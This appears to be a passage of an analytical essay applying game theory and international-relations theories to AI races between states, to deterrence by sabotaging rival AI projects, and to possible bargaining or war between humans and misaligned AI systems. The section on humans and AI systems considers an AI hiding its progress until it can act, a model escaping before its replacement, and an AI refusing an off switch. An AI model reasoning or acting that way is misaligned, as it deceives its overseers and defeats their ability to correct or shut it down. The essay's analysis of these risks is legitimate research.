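They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the cost is 12, so that speeding up has a net advantage of 20 if AGI arrives in that round, while careful development yields 1 more in any round without AGI. Restraint is stable if the chance of AGI in each round is 1%, but not if it is 10%, because the expected advantage of speeding up then exceeds that of careful development. In this model, agreements get harder to keep as AGI comes closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build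 up before AGI arrives, such as misuse and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing are reasons not to race. If superintelligence can overwhelm every army on Earth, losing control of it would be catastrophic for the state that built it. The sudden jump in capability that would make it decisive would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Rivals might go to war to stop the project, and if it succeeded, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

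They take no position on how likely people are to lose control, and say that a non-negligible chance of these dangers would make both states prefer not to build. But a non-negligible chance is not always enough. In the example above, a 10% risk of disaster did not make restraint preferable, because racing alone was still worth 90 and joint restraint only 70. Their conclusion holds only if the total risk is higher or the states believe joint restraint is nearly as good as winning. If restraint were worth 95, a 10% risk would be enough.

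Their own example shows how a state that puts survival first could still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if the United States does not. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement that reduced China's chance of building to 5% would reverse the decision without making the technology any safer.

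Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, racing together 2, and holding back alone 0. They first lower the value of racing together to 1 because of the dangers. Racing is still better whatever the rival does, so this change only makes the likely outcome worse for both sides. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3 because winning may not bring a decisive advantage. Racing and restraint are now equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against one that races, so racing is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race.

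The payoffs are only illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think disaster may be much worse than its assigned payoff. Their stronger argument is that a rival's choice can change. A country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary, while cooperation, monitoring and penalties could make the rival less likely to race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a threshold for when the risk of disaster makes it no longer worthwhile to race against a rival that holds back. It sets the value of nobody building superintelligence at zero. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% risk of disaster. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state can't lose while its rival is holding back.

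The worse it is to lose, however, the surer each side must be that the other will hold back before it should do the same. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, with a 20% risk of disaster. Each side should hold back if it is more than 44% sure that the other will. If losing is worth −10 instead, it needs to be more than 81% sure. Fear of a rival's victory could therefore make cooperation very hard to achieve, even though the game remains an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

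Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two countries race, with a 15% risk of disaster if the winner raced, or pause to make their work completely safe. They measure the cost of disaster against a safe win, which is worth 1. For evenly matched countries and a winner-take-all prize, their formulas give these results at the lower of the two levels of uncertainty they illustrate:

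- If disaster costs less than about 1.6, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, it is an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If winning gives only 70% of that advantage, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. So doubts that winning would be decisive make a pause easier to sustain, even if nobody changes their mind about safety.

When countries are unequal, the leader may pause while the weaker country races, which simple realism would not suggest. This happens if the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice and disaster lowers payoffs by 1.5. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the weaker country races because it needs to gamble.

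Roussel and colleagues present this as a case for a moratorium, but in their formulas a country that pauses can still win. The model therefore describes a shift to slower and perfectly safe development better than it describes a ban. Under a real ban nobody would get the prize, so the ban's stability would depend on how each country valued a world without superintelligence. The 15% figure is also an assumption, based on surveys of AI researchers whose answers vary widely.

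*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents the most pessimistic model. Suppose a country spends 10 to deploy an AI, which has a 50% chance of working and earning it 100, and a 50% chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses 1,000. A country that deploys first can expect 50 − 500 − 10, or −460. If it waits, its rival deploys and it can expect −500. So it deploys, even though it expects a large loss. If each country would lose 10,000 in a disaster, the figures would be −4,960 and −5,000, and deploying would still be better by 40.

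The harm from a disaster cancels out because both countries suffer it whichever of them deploys. Tan calls the range of values in which countries deploy despite an expected loss the suicide region, and finds that it grows as the possible disaster gets worse. But the result requires a country to believe strongly that its rival will deploy if it doesn't, and that the rival's AI will be just as dangerous as its own. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, it would be worth 0, which is far better than −460. Tan argues that RAND's model describes the choice before a race begins, while this one describes a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but the mathematics can't show whether a particular rival would really go ahead.

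Fear of disaster can even make a country deploy sooner. If it thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of working and its rival's only 40%, waiting is worth −600, so deploying first is better by 140 instead of 40. Both countries may think their own AI is more likely to work, and the one that worries most about disaster then has the strongest reason to hurry.

Tan proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the prize. If the country that came second received 40% of the prize's value, each country's expected payoff would be −480 and neither would gain by going first. Sharing the prize is the same remedy as B handing over one unit in Grieco's problem. A realist would ask who could make a country with a decisive advantage pay for harm or share the prize.

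Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks, but one may be far more confident than the other. In the game with a prize of 100, suppose A puts the risks at 10% and 20%, while B puts them at 40% and 50%. A will race whatever B does. B would prefer that both hold back, but if it knows A's estimates it will race too, because it expects to get 30 by racing and 12 by holding back. One confident government can therefore start a race that the other would rather avoid. If B instead put the risks at 50% and 90%, it would hold back and A would race alone.

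## Testing whether shifts in power lead to conflict

A country that is losing an AI race could attack the leader's project while it still has the means. People may face a similar choice with an AI that they can stop today but might not be able to stop next year. Thucydides similarly attributed the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. But the declining side could also ask for a deal, so anyone who predicts war from a shift in power has to explain why no deal would work.

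### Why war is puzzling

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. If A's chance of winning is p, and the costs of war to A and B are a and b as shares of the prize, A's share can be anything between p − a and p + b, which in this example is between 30% and 70%.

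Realists have trouble explaining why states fight instead of settling. Waltz wrote that wars occur because nothing prevents them, but anarchy doesn't obviously stop states from reaching a less destructive settlement. The security dilemma doesn't explain this either, since two frightened states would still save money and lives by making a deal. Fearon thinks structural realism must explain how rational states can miss such deals, because otherwise the causes of war must lie in human nature or in particular governments. He finds two good explanations.

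One reason states may fail to reach an agreement is private information. If each state were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 would satisfy both. They could share what they know, but a weak state has reason to exaggerate its strength, and a strong state might spoil its plan of attack by revealing it. Smaller disagreements about who would win need not prevent a deal. If each state put its chances at 65%, each would value war at $45, and they could still agree. If each put its chances at 75%, each would value war at $55, and no division would satisfy both.

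The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but once stronger it would have had every reason to push, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon doesn't think this alone caused the war, only that it made Germany more willing to risk one. A declining state in this position fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. The problem can arise even when the state understands its rival correctly, so reassurance about motives will not help.

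Fearon also considers indivisible prizes, such as the Spanish throne that France and Prussia quarrelled over in 1870. People sometimes describe superintelligence as such a prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that the two sides could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them and avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser might not accept the result, so this is also a commitment problem.

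### How large a shift is too large

A numerical example illustrates Powell's main point. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 today and another 100 tomorrow. Each side loses 10 if they go to war, and the winner of a war today takes both prizes. A has a 70% chance of winning today but would have only a 10% chance tomorrow.

If A fights today, it can expect 130 (70% of 200, minus 10). If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole 100 today. Tomorrow B could get 80 by fighting (90% of 100, minus 10), so it will not accept less, leaving A at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to A, so A attacks.

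A deal that gave A 135 over the two days and B 65 would be better for both than a war today, from which B can expect only 50. But A would have to receive 35 of its share tomorrow, leaving B with 65 when it could get 80 by fighting. A knows that B would therefore break the deal.

If A's chance falls only to 50%, A could get at least 40 tomorrow, by fighting if necessary. B can also hand over 100 today, so peace is worth at least 140 to A and a deal exists. In this example, no deal works if A's chance falls below 20%, and one always exists if it stays above 40%. Between those levels, the outcome depends on how hard B will bargain tomorrow.

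Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the rising side's power grows by more than the two sides save by not fighting. B can secure 50 by fighting today and 80 by waiting, a rise of 30, but the two sides save only 20 by not fighting. The condition also covers surprise attacks, because a state that decides not to strike first shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to do so.

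More destructive wars make peaceful deals possible in more cases. If each side lost 20 by going to war, A could expect 120 from fighting and as much as 130 from peace. Powell also analyses a version that goes on indefinitely, in which power shifts once and permanently. If the states are patient and war destroys a fifth of what they are dividing, they are sure to fight when the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough for this result to apply.

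### Whether an attack would stop the rise

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, a war today also settles tomorrow's division. If B instead recovers overnight and is as strong tomorrow as it would have been without the war, A can expect 60 from fighting today and at most 20 tomorrow. That total of at most 80 is far less than A would get from a war that ended B's rise, and much less than B could offer A to keep the peace.

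The rising side may also be able to slow down. Fearon points out that when European powers gained territory, they sometimes let their rivals gain some too, partly to remove the temptation to attack. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes research by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who trace most large, rapid shifts in power to decisions to build new weapons, not to economic growth. A state can decide not to build such weapons if it expects that doing so would provoke an attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace holds if states can see what their rivals are building, but if states can hide it, a rival may attack on suspicion, even when the suspicion is wrong. They apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

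Even a large, hidden shift in power does not make war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The theory is better at identifying dangerous situations than at predicting how a particular government will respond to them.

### Humans and AI systems

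Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to people and AI systems. He places his analysis in the realist tradition because it looks for the causes of war in relative power and incentives, not in the motives of particular leaders. The label fits, because the part of his argument about commitment problems depends on anarchy. A court that could enforce a bargain between people and AIs would remove those problems.

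As in his work with Salib, Goldstein considers misaligned AI systems of roughly human-level power. Far stronger systems would have no need to bargain with people. If AI systems passed through the human-level range in a few months, his model would apply only to that short period, and any bargain made then would have to hold after the systems became far stronger.

The AIs would not need a government of their own. Many copies of one model might act together, or a large AI-run corporation might become strong enough to resist a state. Goldstein thinks civil war is also possible, especially in a country with weak institutions.

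**Information.** People and AIs would find it hard to estimate who would win a war between them. No such war has ever happened, and multiple-choice test scores are poor evidence of how an AI would perform in one. Some weapons that kill people, such as nerve gas, would not damage a data centre. Goldstein admits that two sides that are equally unsure might still settle on the same odds. But they may reason from the evidence in very different ways. Some people may also assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so see no need to bargain with them.

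Better information would usually help, but Powell points out that it can also make war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions partly because it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it became more certain. If a test showed that an AI wanted something people could never accept, they might shut it down at once.

Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining power for three reasons. Models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. Sudden gains are the most dangerous because they leave little time to find allies or reach a settlement.

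In Powell's example the declining side attacks, and in a conflict between people and AI, that side would be people. The AI would have reason to wait and hide its progress, unless it expected people to strike first. This fits Bostrom's treacherous turn better than an early uprising. However, an individual model may be losing power even while AI as a whole is gaining it. Companies regularly replace their models, and a model's successor might not share its goals. A model with a 5% chance of escaping this month and no chance after its replacement might try now, if failure would leave it little worse off.

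Some of the most obvious compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and people who let an AI improve itself would be weaker too. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and their refusal led to a war that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid.

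**Focal points.** Once a war has begun, both sides may want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each should therefore hold back if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often find such limits without talking, because some limits are conspicuous, such as a river, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons.

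These limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so people could not easily agree to spare one kind of target if the AIs spared another. This is a stronger reason to think a war would be terrible than to think one would happen. If both sides foresaw how terrible it would be, they would have more reason to make a deal.

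### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein suggests better measurements of what AI systems can do, more interpretability research and war games that involve AI. He would also limit how fast AI improves and how much people use AI systems to improve other AI systems. To create focal points, he suggests keeping military and civilian AI clearly separate, and perhaps publishing a price list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. He also suggests that people might give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica.

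Powell's argument most directly supports slowing AI down. In the example, A attacks when its chance of winning will fall to 10%, but can make a deal when it will fall only to 50%. People could also impose a limit without the AI's consent while they still control its computers, though companies and states in a race would have reason to evade it. Giving the AI its own territory is riskier. Both sides could recognise the border, but the AI would also gain land, energy and a place to build, which it might later use to attack.

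Goldstein and Salib propose trade and legal rights for AI systems. Goldstein also suggests making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or helping them found their own, because democracies almost never fight one another. But the evidence for this democratic peace comes entirely from human states, whose voters suffer from war in ways that AI voters might not.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a state may decide that fighting to eliminate the enemy would be cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. People who had to guard against a hostile AI for decades might be tempted to attack it for the same reason. Cheaper monitoring would reduce both that temptation and the danger from the AI.

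### Whether an AI could keep its word

The war in Powell's example happens because B cannot bind itself to be generous once it is strong. Human governments have this problem because leaders change their minds and nobody can inspect their intentions. But DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AI systems could make believable commitments that people cannot. Training could build a commitment into a system, and interpretability tools could let others check that it was there. If B were an AI that could prove it would give A 35 tomorrow, A would have no reason to attack.

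This is a serious objection to Goldstein's pessimism, because the AI is the rising party and its promises matter most. But DiGiovanni's model covers bargaining between two AIs, and it assumes that all their commitments are fully credible and that neither has private information. It does not show that people could verify an AI's promise, and current interpretability tools are not reliable enough for that. The promise would also have to bind the AI's copies and successors, since an AI that sincerely bound itself could still leave an unbound copy on another computer.

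The ability to commit can also cause conflict. If one AI commits itself to taking at least half of a resource and another commits itself to taking 70%, no division will satisfy both. Each may want to commit first so that the other must give way, and may try to avoid learning what the other has committed to, because a threat cannot influence an AI that has not heard it. DiGiovanni allows for conditional commitments that would make such clashes less likely. For example, an AI might demand everything if it could prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accept half. But the model does not assume that the AIs will make compatible demands.

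### Attacking a rival's AI project

If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, commitment problems between states become unusually severe. A country about to build it could promise to share the wealth and leave its rivals alone. The rivals might gladly accept, but once the country had superintelligence, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. The rivals also could not be sure how close the country was to building it. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show which algorithms it runs, and a company may keep its best models secret.

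However, an attack might not solve the rivals' problem. In 1981 Israel bombed a single Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, but an AI project can have many data centres, and engineers can copy a trained model to new computers. A nuclear-armed country might also retaliate, which makes this kind of war extremely dangerous. By Powell's reasoning, that danger should leave more room for a deal, unless the rivals think defeat by a superintelligence would be just as bad.

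Several researchers at RAND would rather reduce the fear that drives such attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, worries about what the United States or China would do if either thought the other was about to succeed. He proposes restraint, reassurance and resilience on both sides as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also want to weaken the belief that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If resilience kept A's chance tomorrow at 50% instead of 10%, A could wait rather than attack. But A would do so only if it believed its defences could withstand a system that nobody had yet built.

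### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to upset the balance of power. Sabotage might begin with covert interference in training and escalate to open cyberattacks or the bombing of data centres. If every state expected sabotage, none would try for a monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

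The idea agrees with Debs and Monteiro's finding that a visible project and a believable threat can keep the peace. Both conditions are hard to meet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works through them in a critique of the proposal. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives seven conditions for deterrence:

1. A rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. Others can detect when it crosses the line.
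3. The rival knows where the line is.
4. The state making the threat is able to carry it out.
5. It is also willing to, despite the cost to itself.
6. The harm it threatens outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest, as their main red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this is very late, because such a project might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that AI projects advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable.

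Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, and nobody has tested how severe it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the United States would know if its own power grid failed, whereas automated research would take place inside a rival's buildings.

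Gradual progress would make a red line harder to draw, but it would also make a deal easier, because each shift in power would be small. The worst case is progress that looks gradual from outside and then jumps suddenly, with no clear warning and no time to bargain.

Hendrycks and his colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can threaten the right project. Intelligence agencies could supply some of that knowledge at first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to watch rival projects in any case, and hope that states will later agree to checks on data centres.

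### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Engineers can restart training from a saved copy, and a country can rebuild its data centres. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

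Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI currently depends on enormous data centres, weakly guarded company secrets and fragile supplies of advanced chips, which powerful states could block for months or years. Delay also has some value in Powell's model because it splits one large shift in power into smaller ones that the two sides may be able to bargain over.

Delay alone may not deter anyone, though. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state would lose its program if it gave in and would lose much the same if its rival carried out the threat. Suppose a state values success at 100, stopping at 0 and being successfully sabotaged at −10. It will stop only if it thinks sabotage has more than a 91% chance of working. If the attacker also hit other targets, so that the state valued being successfully attacked at −50, a chance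 above 67% would be enough, but the attacker would then be threatening a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue despite the threat of sabotage. They think the threat would still slow it down, because it would have to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that mutual sabotage would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

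Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state would carry out a threat of sabotage. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program and expect states to accept it as self-defence once they understand the danger. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case is a poor guide to a confrontation between the United States and China.

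Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state may be unable to identify an attacker or to strike back after an attack, abilities that matter for nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM states act before the danger arrives, so they do not need to retaliate, and that fear of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody would know who was responsible. This answers part of the criticism, but they also want early, limited attacks to serve as warnings, and a warning is not much use if the victim mistakes it for an equipment failure or blames the wrong country.

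They are also right that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone endorsed MAIM. Rehman and colleagues worry about attacks based on poor intelligence, and Debs and Monteiro's work suggests this worry applies to any race in which states can hide what they are building. The case for MAIM therefore depends on whether it would create enough openness to make mistaken attacks less common.

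MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to detect than a change in how a company does its research, and rivals would have more time to respond. But everyone would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Wildeford and Delaney mention that a lagging country might steal the leader's model. In a comment on their article, a defender of MAIM replied that theft would be a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would reduce the shift in power without destroying anything. But if the stolen system were misaligned, two countries might lose control of it instead of one.

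## What the rival theories predict, and how they have done with states

People have long used realism, institutionalism and constructivism to explain what states do, but have only very recently applied them to AI. A reader who wants to apply one of them to AI should know how it is supposed to work and how well it has predicted what states do.

### Cooperation between egoists

The institutionalist mechanism comes from the theory of repeated games. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained it in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), using a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs in each round:

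- T = 5 for cheating a partner who cooperates (the temptation)
- R = 3 each if both cooperate (the reward)
- P = 1 each if both cheat (the punishment)
- S = 0 for cooperating with a cheat (the sucker's payoff)

If the two sides meet only once, both cheat. If they expect to meet again, each has to weigh today's gain from cheating against the cooperation it would lose later. Let w be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. This weight is low if the player is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

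Suppose each side cooperates until the other cheats and never cooperates again after that. The two choices are then worth:

Always cooperating: R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

Cheating now: T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, w must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A player with a w of 0.9 gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by cheating, so it cooperates even if it cares nothing for the other side.

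When one player uses a more forgiving strategy, the other must be more patient for cooperation to last. Axelrod invited experts to submit strategies to two computer tournaments, and tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, won both. A player could exploit it by cheating in every second round. That is unprofitable only if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two-thirds here.

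Keohane's *After Hegemony* applied this reasoning to institutions. An institution makes cheating easier to detect, sets a standard for what counts as cheating, links deals so that cheating on one puts the others at risk, and saves governments from negotiating each deal from scratch. It can do this without the power to punish anyone. Keohane also argued that institutions can outlive the dominance of the state that set them up, because keeping an old one is easier than building a new one.

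The formula shows why it matters how quickly cheating is noticed. If a cheat can collect 5 for k rounds before the other side notices, cooperation requires wᵏ to be at least 0.5. A player with a w of 0.9 will stay honest if the other side would notice within six rounds, but not if it would take seven.

Axelrod's best-known example is the Western Front in the First World War, where the same units faced each other for months and often shot to miss. Generals eventually broke up these truces by ordering raids, since they could check whether a raid had taken place.

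### When one victory ends the game

The threat to withdraw cooperation deters cheating only if the cheated side can still carry it out. Suppose that a side that cheats wins outright and collects 5 in every round from then on, because its rival can no longer retaliate. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − w) and cooperating 3/(1 − w), so cheating is better for any w, and patience no longer makes cooperation the better choice.

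If cheating brings a decisive victory only with probability q, and otherwise leads to mutual cheating, the condition becomes

w(1 − q) ≥ 0.5

A player with a w of 0.9 will cooperate as long as q is below about 44%. So an institutionalist can accept that a decisive prize would wreck an AI agreement and still think an agreement is possible, because the prize may well not be decisive. Early detection also helps, because if a forbidden project takes ten rounds to finish and inspectors find it after two, the other side still has time to respond.

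Cooperation also breaks down when both sides know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can be punished in it for cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The same applies to an AI system that knows when its owners will replace it.

### How parties become enemies

Wendt asks why the two sides have those payoffs. In his 1992 article he imagines two parties, Ego and Alter, who meet with no shared history. Ego makes a gesture, perhaps an advance or a retreat. Alter guesses what it means and responds, and Ego interprets the response. After enough rounds, each has firm expectations about the other and about itself, because it has learned to play the role the other treats it as having. Wendt's example is a visit from an alien civilisation. People would be nervous, but he doubts they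 would assume an attack was coming before the visitors had done anything.

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt describes three roles that states can learn. Enemies do not recognise each other's right to exist and put no limit on violence. Rivals recognise that right but may still fight for limited aims. Friends settle their disputes without force and help each other against outsiders. Wendt thinks states have mostly been rivals since the seventeenth century, which would explain why so many weak ones survive.

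States can follow the rules of a role because someone forces them to, because it serves their interests, or because they think the rules are right. Wendt asks why the United States doesn't conquer the Bahamas, which it could easily do. He doubts that American leaders refrain because they have calculated that conquest would be against their interests. A norm that people have absorbed this deeply should survive a change in incentives that would end compliance based on self-interest.

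Wendt concedes a lot to realism by accepting that a single predatory state can push all the others into self-help, at least before they have learned to identify with one another. He also writes more about how roles persist than about which role two newcomers will learn, so it is hard to make forecasts from his account without already knowing a good deal about the parties.

### Predictions for AI

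Tallberg and colleagues suggest that theories about power, interests and ideas, along with theories about non-state actors, could all help to explain international rules on AI. Power, interests and ideas correspond roughly to the three schools. Their predictions for AI might look like this:

| | AI races | AI systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | States match their rivals' progress and accept only limits that cost them little | Systems that could be destroyed and have no protector gather power, and gather less once they are protected | A leading state keeps to a costly limit that it could profitably break; protecting AI systems makes no difference |
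| **Institutionalism** | Limits hold where states can detect cheating in time and expect further dealings | Systems keep bargains while future deals are worth more than cheating, and break them in a known last round | States reject limits that are safe and easy to check; systems cheat as often when detection is likely as when it is not |
| **Constructivism** | States race hardest against those they see as enemies, whatever the balance of capabilities | Systems act out the roles they have learned, even where their incentives are the same | States fear a friend's lead as much as an enemy's; changing a system's role does not change its conduct |

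Many observations fit more than one of the three theories. An agreement to limit something of little value that is easy to count would fit both realism and institutionalism. An AI system that gathers resources when nothing threatens it supports none of the three, because instrumental convergence already explains that behavior. The useful cases are those in which the theories make different predictions, and researchers have studied several of these among states.

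### Balancing outside Europe

Waltz wrote that hegemony, the dominance of one state, has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". But theorists developed this idea from modern European history and then tested it mainly on the same history. *The Balance of Power in World History*, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), collects eight case studies from outside modern Europe. They cover the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

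They counted an action as balancing only if a state meant it to check the power that might dominate the whole system. Forming an alliance or copying the leader's weapons or methods of government could count, but allying with the leader against a local enemy did not. They also assessed states' behaviour separately from the outcome, so the theory could be right about behaviour even if it was wrong about the result.

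The result "over and over again" was hegemony. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues published the findings in 2007 as *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, which discusses several reasons why balancing can fail. Each state would rather let another do the resisting, and when several powers are ambitious, it may be unclear which is the real danger. A rising empire can also buy off some of its opponents or bribe officials in their governments. Empires that learned to govern what they conquered could use it to conquer more.

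Eight cases are not many, and Rome and Assyria are famous because they succeeded. Still, the evidence is a serious problem for Waltz. It is less serious for realism in general, since the realist Robert Gilpin had argued in 1981 that states would repeatedly achieve dominance because they gained from expanding. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which summarises a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weak version is consistent with it, but only if it separates Waltz's account of what pushes states to balance from his prediction that a balance will result.

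Waltz's theory gives weaker grounds than his confidence suggests for hoping that other states, or other AI systems, would combine in time against a leader. How much weaker depends on whether a lead in AI makes it easier to extend that lead, as conquering farmland made further conquest easier.

### Power and survival

Realists say that states seek power to survive, and Fazal's *State Death* shows that survival was once a real concern. Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer do. But she found only a tenuous statistical link between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were much more likely to disappear, because neither rival could trust the other to leave them alone. This commitment problem could threaten strong buffer states as well as weak ones.

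Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, widened the sample to include territories that govern themselves without diplomatic recognition, such as Somaliland. He found no relation between a state's strength and its death, and states that won wars did not last longer. These results count against the simple claim that more power means more safety, but they do not show that power is useless to a state under threat, because strong states may also take more risks.

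After 1945 the violent death of states almost stopped. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) she points out that even when American forces overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, they left the borders unchanged. This looks like a success for constructivism, though many realists could also accept a norm that depends on the strongest state's support.

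Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare but that attempts to take parts of them were far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now they more often seize a small, thinly populated area with no garrison and hope the owner will not fight for it. According to New Books Network, Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 and calls this kind of fait accompli the main form of conquest today.

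A norm against conquest forbids small seizures as well as large ones. Altman reasons that if the small ones have continued, states hold back because of the danger of war rather than because taking land is wrong. He concludes that most of the evidence for the norm's effect "withers" under the new data. Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) also finds that outside the developed world, state death became less likely after 1945, but only for unrecognised territories, which a norm between sovereign states is not supposed to protect.

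Not all of this supports realism either. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) finds that the value of the land usually cannot explain why states seize it, and traces many attempted seizures to officers who wanted to advance their careers. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) questions the debate's starting point, arguing that conquest was not simply normal in the nineteenth century.

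### Whether the norm is eroding

Borders were surprisingly stable during the Cold War, and Methfessel (2025), in *Territorial conflicts on the world stage*, calls the norm very robust in that period. Unlike most recent seizures, Russia's annexations in Ukraine involve large areas that other countries recognise as Ukrainian. The American attitude has changed too. President Trump recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019, and in 2025 he mused about annexing Canada and Greenland. This counts against Wendt's suggestion that American leaders do not even think about annexation.

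In an interview with Columbia Law School, the legal scholar Monica Hakimi argues that growing doubt about whether the United States would defend existing borders puts the ban on annexation at systemic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the ban on war with helping to prevent wars between great powers, but says that violations by powerful states and selective enforcement have gradually weakened it.

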